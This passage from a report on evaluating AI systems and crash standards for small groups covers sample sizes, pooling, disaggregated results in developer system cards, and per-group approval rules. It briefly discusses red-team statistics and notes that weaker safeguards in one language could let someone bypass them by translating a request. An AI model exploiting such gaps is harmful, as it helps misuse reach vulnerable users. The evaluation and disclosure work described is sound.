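They also compared four models that classify satellite images, all with about 60% accuracy. One model had the best average loss, and a different one had the best worst-case result. On images from later years, the model with the best worst-case result was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On later images from Africa, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 31% to 33%. This is only one dataset, but the worst-case measure identified the better model without using any of the later images.

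The method doesn't protect groups smaller than α, and it can't separate groups by an unrecorded trait. The worst-off 5% may also have little in common, which makes the problem harder to explain or fix. Losses are also hard to compare between groups. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable result can differ between groups of patients. A high loss may therefore reflect a condition that is hard to predict rather than a flaw in the model.

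### Missing labels, and who decides

All of these methods except slice discovery generally need a record of who belongs to which group or who is exposed to the cause, and often there isn't one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter in medicine don't always match the information developers have. Few chatbot users have stated their ethnicity or health, and although evaluators can ask, many users would object.

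The usual alternative is to guess which group each person belongs to. Gender Shades inferred skin type from photographs, which is fairly safe because skin type is visible. Guessing race or gender is riskier, because the guess may be wrong and some people object to being assigned such a label. Barocas and colleagues suggest that evaluators can sometimes avoid this by testing observable properties, such as hairstyle, though they then learn little about how the system treats women or Black people as groups.

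A group may also have good reasons to stay out of the data. Bergman and colleagues note that being represented in a dataset typically means being surveilled. A community that distrusts the police may not want better face recognition if it requires collecting more images of its members' faces. Evaluators should ask a group before collecting its data, and report the group as untested if it declines.

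Developers tend to test the groups they had in mind when they built the system. Many also start from categories in American or European law, which can fit badly in places like India, where the standard groupings are different. Outside evaluators may notice other groups and are often more credible, but they usually see only the system's answers and may lack the money for a large test.

Barocas and colleagues also distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis carefully enough to settle it. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. Developers could reasonably explore widely, since they hold the logs and know the system's parts, while outsiders confirm the results for a short list of groups on data the developer hasn't seen. People from the affected groups should help write that list. It should also be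 short because results for groups with little data are imprecise.

### Which method would have caught the air bags

A test group with the same mix of people as the users would almost certainly have missed the danger. At the death rate of the 1996 and 1997 models, the expected number of deaths in a trial fleet of 100,000 ordinary families would have been about 0.14 in just over two years, so most likely no one would have died.

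A search of the data before sale would have found nothing, because the official tests used only one kind of body. A search might have helped investigators later, once crash reports had accumulated.

Testing the extremes could have worked only if the tester had chosen the right ones. A tester who chose the smallest adult but left the seat near the middle might have approved the car, because moving the seat three inches changed the result in NHTSA's Acura tests. The tester would also have needed to set a limit for neck injury and run a mild crash as well as a severe one.

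The most promising method was to start from the cause of harm. An engineer who knew how fast the airbag burst out could have asked who might be pressed against it, put a dummy there and fired the bag in a parked car. The government had discussed this risk in 1977, more than two decades before it adopted such tests.

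## Statistics of small groups: sample sizes, chance and fair comparison

An evaluator needs enough tests of each group to support a conclusion about it. With too few, a system that often fails a group can pass by luck, or it can seem to serve a group worse than the others when it doesn't.

### What a clean run of tests proves

If a system's true failure rate for a group is p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a system does pass them all, statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3/n unless n is very small.

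| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

A random sample of 10,000 requests will contain about 50 from a group that makes up 0.5% of users. If the system passes all 10,000, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.03% for users as a whole but nearly 6% for that group. Drug companies use the same calculation when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for age and gender subgroups, with the number of patients in the subgroup as the sample size.

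Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts. Passing all 520 prompts in one set puts a model's failure rate below 0.57%. But a model that gave harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of passing them all. Ruling out that rate takes nearly 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, far more than most small groups could supply.

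More probing tests can partly make up for a small number of tests. Kaur describes an expert whose attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attack would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts that rarely draw out the harm. These success rates are invented, and an evaluator would need a model already known to be unsafe to measure real ones.

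The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If an evaluator writes 20 prompts and makes 25 versions of each, a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. A rough correction is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 500 prompts are worth about 147 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to 2%.

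The British test of police face searches found no false matches at the stricter threshold. But the test included 60 Black women, and if each is counted only once, the upper limit on the false match rate for Black women is about 5%. This is the most cautious way to count, so the real limit is probably somewhat lower.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, found that treating recordings from the same speaker as independent can change a conclusion. They reanalysed 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, transcribed by five speech recognition systems. When they treated every recording as independent, the errors seemed to depend on particular combinations of race and gender. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, they still found differences by race and by gender, but no clear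 evidence of an extra effect from the combination.

### Oversampling and reweighting

An evaluator can get more data on a small group by testing it more often than its share of users would suggest, which pollsters call oversampling. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a 2016 survey that interviewed 543 Hispanic people, compared with 291 in an earlier survey of about the same size. The pollsters gave each Hispanic respondent less weight in the national figures so that the group's share of those figures matched its share of the population.

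Suppose an AI evaluator uses 300 of 10,000 tests on a group that makes up 0.5% of users. The system fails 10% of those tests and 1% of the other 9,700. The raw failure rate is 1.27%, which is too high because the small group is overrepresented. Weighting each group's rate by its true share of users gives 0.5% × 10% + 99.5% × 1%, or about 1.05%. Compared with sampling in proportion to users, the evaluator runs six times as many tests on the small group and 250 fewer on everyone else.

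NHTSA does the same with its national crash sample. According to *Crash Investigation Sampling System* (Zhang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019), crashes that killed someone in a towed passenger vehicle made up about 0.5% of the crashes it covers, but the designers wanted them to be 5% of the sample. Crashes in which nobody in an older car was hurt made up 24% of crashes but only 6% of the planned sample. On those figures, each of these injury-free crashes has to count about 39 times as much as a fatal one in national estimates. A few heavily weighted cases can make such estimates unstable, so NHTSA's statisticians cap the largest weights.

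Weighting can correct a group's share of a sample, but it doesn't make the people sampled typical of their group. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* compared the crime victims in a very large American survey with FBI figures. Black people made up 13.5% of the victims in the survey and 26% in the FBI's count. The two sources may define victims differently, but the gap suggests that a subgroup can be unrepresentative even when the whole survey is representative. Similarly, 300 Tamil prompts from university students would be weak evidence of how well a chatbot serves older Tamil speakers, however the prompts were weighted.

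Evaluators can also oversample the cases a model is likely to get wrong. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided cases into categories, favoured cases on which the model seemed unsure, and reweighted the results. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, an estimate of that rate from 100 labels chosen this way had about a ninth of the mean squared error of one from a random sample. But they gave each category labels in proportion to its size, because without labels they couldn't know how much the errors varied within each one. A small group would get few labels, so an evaluator using the method to compare groups would also need to set a minimum number for each.

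### Chance and the worst group

Collecting worst-group results creates the opposite risk, because the worst of many results is probably partly bad luck. The table shows the median best and worst results for 20 hypothetical groups on which a system has the same true failure rate, 5%.

| Tests per group | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 6.3% |

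With 100 tests per group, a report would typically show the system failing nine times as often on one group as on another, even though its true failure rate is the same for all of them. Measured failure rates vary more for smaller groups, so these groups tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a ranking.

Significance tests alone still produce false alarms across many comparisons. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each one must meet a threshold of 0.25%.

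The correction makes real failures easier to miss. Suppose one group's true failure rate is 10%, and the evaluator compares its 100 tests with a known rate of 5% elsewhere. Without the correction, the evaluator flags the group at 10 or more failures, which happens 55% of the time. The correction raises the threshold to 13, which the group reaches only 20% of the time. If missing a harmful failure is worse than a false alarm, it makes more sense to flag groups generously and then run fresh tests on them. Another 300 tests will probably bring a group that had nine failures by luck back towards 5%, but not a group with a real problem.

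A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups fare equally well. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. That is about twelve times as many as it takes to rule out a 1% failure rate in a single group.

The comparison also needs the right baseline. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people, then examined 738 pairs of traits, such as being Muslim and being a woman. People with both traits can be further from the reference group than people with either trait alone even if the two biases merely add up, yet many audits report this greater distance as intersectional bias. For example, if a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points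 higher on depression, and these biases simply add up, Muslim women are five points from the reference group, since √(3² + 4²) = 5.

That rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset in 150 artificial datasets where biases only added together. Rahul and colleagues instead compared each pair with the sum of its two separate effects and corrected for the number of comparisons, which cut the average to 0.09. When they rounded answers to a questionnaire scale, their method produced a false flag in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%.

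On 13 real models, it flagged 3.0% of the pairs on average. The largest effects came from gender identity combined with sexual orientation. The team then changed only the identities in otherwise identical descriptions and again found an effect of this combination in all 13 models. This second experiment also showed an effect of caste combined with class in 12 models, which the first experiment had too little data to detect.

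A model may treat people badly even when the test finds no extra effect from combining their traits. In the example above, both biases fully affect Muslim women. An evaluator who wants to protect them should report their total result and use the test for extra effects mainly to look for a cause.

### Pooling information across groups

Some groups are too small for any of these tests. Herlihy and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes to evaluate a program that predicts who will soon be readmitted. The sample included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were 80 or older, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, eight had fewer than ten patients.

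The uncertainty in a small group's failure rate is also hard to estimate. A common method, the bootstrap, draws repeated samples from the group's results and measures how much the rate varies between them. If the group has six tests and no failures, every new sample will also contain no failures, so the estimated uncertainty will be zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes bootstrap intervals as unreliable for extremely small samples.

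Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging can hide large differences. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), a study of introductory physics students, estimated separate scores for 19 Asian groups that were a single group in its earlier data. The groups' average scores before the course ranged from 35.1 to 50.9.

Statistical pooling is usually a better option. The analyst keeps each group separate but moves its estimate towards the average, and moves it further if the group has little data. *MESD* (2026) uses a simple version:

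pooled estimate = (n × group's own result + λ × average result) / (n + λ)

where the analyst chooses λ to set the strength of the pull. Suppose the average failure rate is 5% and λ is 40. A group with three failures in ten tests has a raw rate of 30% and a pooled estimate of 10%. With 120 failures in 400 tests, its raw rate would again be 30%, but the pooled estimate would be 27.7%.

The method of Herlihy and colleagues also uses data from groups that share a trait, so its estimate for older Hispanic women draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people of that age. It includes a separate term for each combination of traits, so a group's estimate can differ from the shared pattern if its data are strong enough. To check the method, the team treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the full population, drew 20 samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with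 the true rates. Pooled estimates were much more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

However, that accuracy is an average over groups, and pooling can make the estimate worse for an unusual group. In the ten-test example, if the group's true failure rate is 30%, pooling hides four-fifths of the gap between that group and the average. In the speech recognition data, pooling lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, who had the highest rate, and raised it for white women, who had the lowest. Bi and colleagues similarly point out that the pooling strength that gives the best average prediction can conceal errors for a small group.

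Newer methods are designed to borrow less information from groups that seem different. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes one, developed for educational tests, that often gives wider intervals when it is unclear whether groups are alike. These reflect the uncertainty better than a narrow interval near the average would. But it takes data to detect that a group is unusual, and the smallest groups have the least. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimate, and collect more cases if there is a plausible reason for a group to differ.

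### When the best predictor makes unequal errors

Large samples remove most of the uncertainty due to chance, but a precisely measured difference in error rates can still be misleading. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain that even the best possible predictor can make more errors for one group if that group has more hard cases.

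Suppose a program predicts whether a patient has a disease, and the available information only separates patients with a 5% risk from patients with a 40% risk. Group A is 90% low-risk and 10% high-risk, while group B is split evenly between the two. To make as few errors as possible, the program should always predict "no disease", since neither risk is above 50%. It will then be wrong for 8.5% of group A and 22.5% of group B.

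A doctor would probably prefer a program that answered "yes" for all high-risk patients, but its results would also differ between the groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the program always answers "no" | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Sick patients found if it flags high-risk patients | 47% | 89% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 7% | 39% |

In both versions, the program treats two patients with the same risk the same way. To check this, an evaluator can reweight the results so that both groups have the same mix of patients. With 70% low-risk and 30% high-risk patients in each group, the program that always answers "no" is wrong 15.5% of the time in both, so the gap disappears, as do the differences in the other two rows.

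Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group at a time and compare the result with that group's actual performance. For group B, the expected error rate is 22.5%. If the program were wrong for 30% of the group, the mix of patients would not explain the extra 7.5 points.

Adjusting for differences in recorded characteristics works only if those characteristics mean the same thing in every group. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on Californian census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. Differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, giving the model each person's race or ethnicity also improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same characteristics implied different chances of coverage in different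 groups.

### What reweighting can excuse

A bad model can also pass this check. Suppose the program is badly trained and answers "yes" for every high-risk patient because it estimates their risk at 90% when it is actually 40%. Its total error rate is now 10.5% in group A and 32.5% in group B. Reweighting also removes this gap, since the program makes the same mistake about high-risk patients in both groups. But the mistake is avoidable, and it mostly affects group B. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Evaluators therefore need to compare the model with a better one, in addition to comparing the groups.

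The "best possible" predictor is also only the best for the information it has. If a new blood test could split the high-risk patients into half with a 5% risk and half with a 75% risk, the lowest achievable error rate would fall from 8.5% to 6% for group A and from 22.5% to 10% for group B. Most of the original gap would then be due to the lack of this test, which better engineering or more spending could fix.

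Evaluators should be especially careful about adjusting for factors a group has little control over. If a speech recognition system fails on noisy recordings, and poorer users have cheaper microphones, adjusting for noise may remove the measured gap without helping those users. Similarly, adjusting crash data for vehicle size doesn't change the fact that a woman in a light car needs protection in that car. A report should give both the adjusted and unadjusted results, because the first helps locate the cause and the second describes what people experience.

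Reweighting also needs comparable cases in each group. If the recorded details nearly determine which group a person belongs to, adjusting for them leaves little or nothing to compare. For example, adjusting for the exact text of a prompt would make it impossible to compare Tamil with English, because no Tamil prompt has the same text as an English one. The evaluator would have to match prompts by meaning or difficulty instead, which takes judgement.

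### When the data leave out the failures

Biased data can invalidate the comparison. If half of the sick people in group B never reach the hospital that supplies the test data, the program that always answers "no" has a recorded error rate of 12.7% for group B, although the true rate is still 22.5%. If the evaluator then reweights both groups to an equal mix of low-risk and high-risk patients, the program appears to be wrong for 13.8% of group B and 22.5% of group A. It seems to work better for group B because many of the patients it would have missed are absent from the data.

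Pfohl and colleagues simulated a similar problem. Among people with the outcome, those in one group had a 50% chance of being included in the data and those in the other had a 25% chance. Everyone else had an 80% chance. A model can then estimate risk accurately in the collected data but be wrong about the full population, by a different amount for each group. Collecting more data in the same way would not reveal the error.

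Deliberate oversampling avoids this problem because the evaluator selects people by group rather than outcome and knows how likely each person was to enter the sample. With hospital records or user complaints, the evaluator doesn't know those probabilities and would have to estimate them from other data, for instance by surveying people in group B who never went to the hospital.

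## Published evaluation reports: what developers say about groups

Outsiders can look for sampling problems like these only if the developer discloses which groups it tested, how many cases it used and where the cases came from. Their main source is the developer's own report, published with a new model. This may be a model card, which describes the model, or a system card, which usually also covers the safeguards around it. These reports show what the company chose to disclose, and they may leave out some of the tests it ran.

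### What a model card was meant to contain

In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document with results for each group and combination of groups, and confidence intervals where possible. Developers would also use the card to explain why they chose those groups, the error measure and the threshold, and to name any relevant group missing from the test data.

The sample card for the smile detector lists eight factors that might matter, from age and race to lighting and humidity, but gives results only for gender and age. The list lets a reader see that nobody had checked race. Without it, a reader who saw good results for women and men could not tell whether anyone had checked.

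Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to test systems on people beyond the expected users. For a system meant for a workplace with similar staff, they suggested one test set that matches the staff and another with people who might be harder for the system to handle, such as children or the elderly.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also recommended outside audits.

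### What developers report in practice

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published at model release with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They used one standardised scheme to score the coverage of seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

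The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

Part of that contrast probably comes from how the team searched. It found outside papers by searching for each subject by name and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but it included developers' reports regardless of what they covered. An outside paper on unequal performance could therefore enter the sample because of its subject. This makes the survey strong evidence that developers report little, but weaker evidence of how much better outsiders do. The team also left out joint evaluations with government institutes and specialist testers, because those concentrate on other dangers, such as biological weapons.

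Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer can report reliably on where its training data came from, and it usually knows far more than anyone else about who uses the product. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that social impact disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a rule.

### Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, on 1 September. The figures here show how often that model responded acceptably in tests. They describe the previous release, since Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Anthropic tested the model alone and then on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a standing set of instructions accompanies every chat. Both columns exclude the further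 safeguards, such as automated monitoring, that the company adds in real use.

| Test | Model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests on 16 subjects, single messages | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 99.53% ± 0.08 |
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.30% ± 0.34 | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |
| Disordered eating, single messages | 95.69% ± 0.96 | 99.43% ± 0.36 |
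| Child safety, single messages | 99.90% ± 0.15 | 99.98% ± 0.05 |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% ± 6 | 100% |

Anthropic pools the results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian into one rate. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, the model alone could have failed on 15% of the prompts in one language and 3.7% in each of the others and still scored 94.67%. The margin of ± 0.73 covers chance variation in the overall rate, not differences between languages. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that output quality varies by language. The card's separate section on multilingual performance covers capability, and a model that answers exam questions well in Hindi may still be easier to misuse in Hindi.

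The card is more informative about differences between subjects. Anthropic explains that the model alone did almost two points worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs.

The self-harm results show how much a breakdown can reveal. Without the claude.ai instructions, the model handled 99.3% of single messages acceptably, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the simulated conversations, in which another AI model played a user at risk. People who use the model through another company's app may not have the protection of those instructions, so they are worth reporting as a separate group. Anthropic urges those companies to add comparable instructions.

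The child safety rows mostly concern requests to abuse or exploit children. They aren't a result about young users, and claude.ai is open only to adults. The card's bias test is a set of questions that invite stereotypes. One introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks which was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. The model answered every such question correctly. This measures the model's assumptions about old people, but it might still serve older users badly.

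Anthropic reports only overall scores for that test, although the questions cover age, race, gender, disability and social class. The bias score is positive when errors lean towards a stereotype and negative when they lean away from it, so opposite biases can cancel out. A model that scored +6% on age questions and −6% on disability questions would score zero overall if both sets had the same number of questions. The published score of −0.91%, on questions that contain the answer, could therefore hide larger biases in both directions.

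Most of the safety rates have intervals, but the number of tests is often missing. A margin of 14 points around 60% implies roughly 50 conversations, if it is an ordinary 95% interval. By the same reasoning, the child safety result for the model alone rests on about 140 conversations. The scores of 100% have no interval, although readers need one most there. If Anthropic also used about 140 conversations on claude.ai, a score of 100% would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

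The numbers Anthropic does publish are helpful. For example, its new test of covert political influence campaigns uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, so readers can tell that the 160 conversations aren't independent.

### OpenAI's card, with separate results for teenagers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) splits some safety results by the user's age. OpenAI tested how well the model followed its rules for under-18s in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. The new model did better than its predecessor in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

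This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues asked for, because teenagers get separate results on harms that matter particularly to them. But the tests ran with under-18 protections switched on, so they leave out teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults. A complete result would combine this score with the share of teenagers the system fails to recognise as under 18.

OpenAI also tests conversations in which signs of self-harm or planned violence build up gradually and no single message is enough to reveal them. It deliberately chose difficult cases, as it did in its earlier mental health tests. It reports 95% intervals for its results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

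Another of OpenAI's measures could be adapted to report on groups. In tests against an attacker who can keep trying, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, so the result reflects the worst case across attempts. The same rule applied to groups would pass a model only if it met the standard for every group tested.

### When a result is missing

A developer may have tested a group even if its report gives no result for that group. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was coming, but a week later the card still hadn't appeared. Google had presumably done the tests, but outsiders had no way to learn what the tests covered.

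Developers also publish relevant material outside model cards, so a search limited to model cards could miss it. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, for example, describes policies written specifically for teenagers and software that checks whether a request breaks them. In other cases, a company describes what its tests found but publishes no figure, so readers can't tell how often a problem occurred. For example, Anthropic's experts reviewed long conversations about disordered eating and reported that the model still tended to calculate calorie figures for users who were restricting their food, usually while trying to persuade them to eat more.

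Anthropic ran the prompts in seven languages but didn't report a rate for each, though it could presumably do so with little extra work. There may be a good reason for leaving the rates out, such as graders who are less reliable in some languages, but Anthropic should then give that reason in the card. An outsider should treat the rate for any unreported group as unknown and ask the developer for it.

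### Changing the weights changes the ranking

Many buyers choose a model from a leaderboard without ever opening a system card. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two AI models' answers and choose the better one. The votes covered 53 models between April and July 2025.

About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI, which probably reflects who visits the site. More than a thousand were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner for 79% of these even though the answers were often nearly identical. The question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" was asked 205 times. The overall ranking counts the votes on all of these prompts.

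Jung and colleagues found that the ranking of models varied with the kind of prompt. They built a tool that lets people choose the kinds they care about, set a weight for each and see the new ranking. An invented example shows how the order can flip:

| | Wins on programming prompts | Wins on other prompts | Overall, 30% programming | Overall, 10% programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 48% | 51.6% | 49.2% |
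| Model Y | 50% | 52% | 51.4% | 51.8% |

Model X leads on the site's mix of prompts, but Model Y is better for anyone who spends less than about 29% of their time on programming.

Ten practitioners tried the tool, and the study suggests it helped them look past the overall ranking, but ten is too few to show that they chose better models. Narrow topics also have little data. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 400 topics, which left each model with an average of only about 13 votes per topic. The votes also record which answer people liked, which may not be the safer one.

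A personal ranking is still an average, so a school that set the weights by pupil numbers would give almost no weight to its two Tamil speakers. The school needs each group's result as well as a way to combine them.

### A specimen table

The table below is invented. It reports how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers to questions about medicines, with 95% intervals.

| Group | Questions tested | Unsafe answers | Rate (interval) | Share of users |
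|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, adults | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% (0.6–1.5) | 70% |
| English, under 18 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% (1.1–3.5) | 8% |
| Spanish, adults | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% (0.9–2.5) | 13% |
| Spanish, under 18 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% (2.1–5.8) | 2% |
| Tamil, adults | 300 | 18 | 6.0% (3.8–9.3) | 0.9% |
| Tamil, under 18 | 40 | 0 | 0% (0–8.8) | 0.1% |
| All tested groups, weighted by share of users | 4,340 | 79 | 1.3% (0.9–1.6) | 94% |
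| Not tested: all other languages (no qualified graders) | 0 | – | Unknown | 6% |

A developer that published only the weighted average would report 1.3%. The full table shows that Tamil-speaking adults got unsafe answers about six times as often as English-speaking adults, and the intervals are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Tamil-speaking teenagers have the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is based on the least evidence.

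The last line matters more than its 6% share suggests. The rate for all users would be about 1.2% if the chatbot never failed in the untested languages, and 7.2% if it always did. The table should also come with notes on the model version, which safeguards were on, who wrote and graded the questions, and how many questions were variants of one another.

### Objections to publishing it

Developers can fill in most of the table without collecting personal data from users, because testers can write the questions and state their own age and language. Some developers will still object on privacy grounds to learning their users' ages or ethnic backgrounds for the rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people choose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone's guess. They also suggest differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise so that nobody can pick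 out an individual from the results. Each group's share of users is harder to obtain, but a range from a voluntary survey would be enough.

Publishing weaknesses could also help people who want to misuse the system. Someone who learns that its safeguards are weaker in Tamil can translate a request into Tamil. This is a serious worry when the user intends harm, and a developer could reasonably fix such a gap before publishing it, or share the details only with a regulator. It is much less serious for medicines or self-harm, where the user is the person at risk. Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic names surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism as subjects on which its model, without the extra safeguards, did worse in long conversations than its predecessor. A rate for each language would reveal about as much, and the developer can keep the prompts secret.

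Readers may misread noisy gaps, for example by concluding that the chatbot is safest for Tamil-speaking teenagers. The raw counts and the interval are meant to prevent this, and a developer can also mark rows with too little data to compare. Some readers will ignore these warnings, but they would learn even less from a single average, which hides the fact that the safety result for those teenagers is based on 40 questions.

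Competition may be the biggest obstacle. A developer that publishes this table will look worse than a rival that publishes only the 1.3% figure, even if the rival's product is more dangerous for every small group. Given what developers told Reuel and colleagues about their priorities, few are likely to publish such a table until large customers or the law requires it.

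## Approval rules: how a standard can require safety for each group

Besides requiring a developer to publish results for each group, a law can keep a product off the market if any group's result is too poor. The US frontal crash standard already does this for a few sizes of dummy.

### A limit for every dummy, or an average for the car

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) sets maximums for the 5th percentile female dummy in a frontal crash, including a head injury score of 700, a neck injury score of 1.0, chest compression of 52 mm, and a force of 6,805 newtons on each thigh. It also limits chest acceleration and neck load. A car must meet all of these limits in both front seats, in addition to the requirements for the male dummy. Cars built since September 2012 must also meet the female dummy's limits in the belted crash at 35 mph, which NHTSA at first required only with the male dummy.

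The car passes only if every reading is at or below its limit. A low head reading can't make up for a neck reading above the limit, and a good result for the man can't make up for a bad one for the woman.

The star ratings instead use averages, as NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) explains. NHTSA estimates each dummy's risk of injury, then averages the driver's and front passenger's risks to get a frontal score. The side score averages the risks for the front and rear seats. The overall score weights the frontal result at 5/12, the side result at 4/12 and rollover at 3/12, in line with each crash type's share of injuries to belted occupants. A risk below 10% earns five stars, 10% to 15% earns four, 15% to 20% earns three, and 20% to 40% earns two.

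Suppose the small female dummy in the front passenger seat has a 25% risk of injury, and every other risk in the formula is 6%. That passenger gets two stars. The frontal average is 15.5%, or three stars, but the overall risk is just under 10%, so the car gets five stars. The formula also gives little weight to small women as drivers, because the small female dummy sits in the driver's seat only in the pole test, which makes up about 3% of the overall score.

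Some commenters warned NHTSA that an overall rating could hide poor results, so it agreed to publish a score for each seat as well. It also rejected General Motors' proposal to weight each seat by how often people use it. In the example, if drivers outnumbered front passengers four to one, that method would have cut the frontal average to 9.8% and raised the frontal rating from three stars to five. NHTSA reasoned that carmakers would then have little incentive to fit advanced protection in every seat.

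NHTSA's star ratings don't count some dangers. If a crash test reveals a problem such as a fuel leak or a door coming open, NHTSA marks the car with a warning symbol, but it can still have a high rating.

### The same results under two rules

The next example is invented. A health service employs nurses to answer a telephone line and tell callers whether they need emergency care. It is considering replacing them with an AI system. The table shows how many emergencies the nurses and the AI system would each miss in a year.

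| Callers with an emergency | Number | Missed by nurses | Missed by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English, under 65 | 70,000 | 2,100 (3%) | 700 (1%) |
| Fluent in English, 65 or over | 25,000 | 1,000 (4%) | 500 (2%) |
| Limited English | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 400 (8%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 3,300 (3.3%) | 1,600 (1.6%) |

If the regulator allows an average of up to 2%, the AI system passes and the nurses fail. Allowing up to 5% in every group instead reverses both results.

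The second rule works only if the regulator names the groups in advance. Otherwise, a developer could merge the older callers with those who have limited English and report a rate of 3% for the combined group, and the AI system would pass. The developer also has reason to test as few groups as possible, because each extra group is another chance to fail, sometimes through bad luck. The crash standard avoids this problem by specifying the dummies and where they sit.

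The injury limits in a standard matter as much as the groups it tests. American law allows the small female dummy's chest to compress by up to 52 mm. Euro NCAP awards no points for the same dummy's chest compression at 34 mm in its 35 and 50 km/h tests, a limit chosen to suit a 65-year-old. In its 56 km/h test, the limit is 42 mm, chosen to suit a 45-year-old. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report these figures in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Ratings are meant to be stricter than legal minimums, but the gap shows that a car can pass a test for small women and still protect older ones poorly.

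### Euro NCAP's mixed rule

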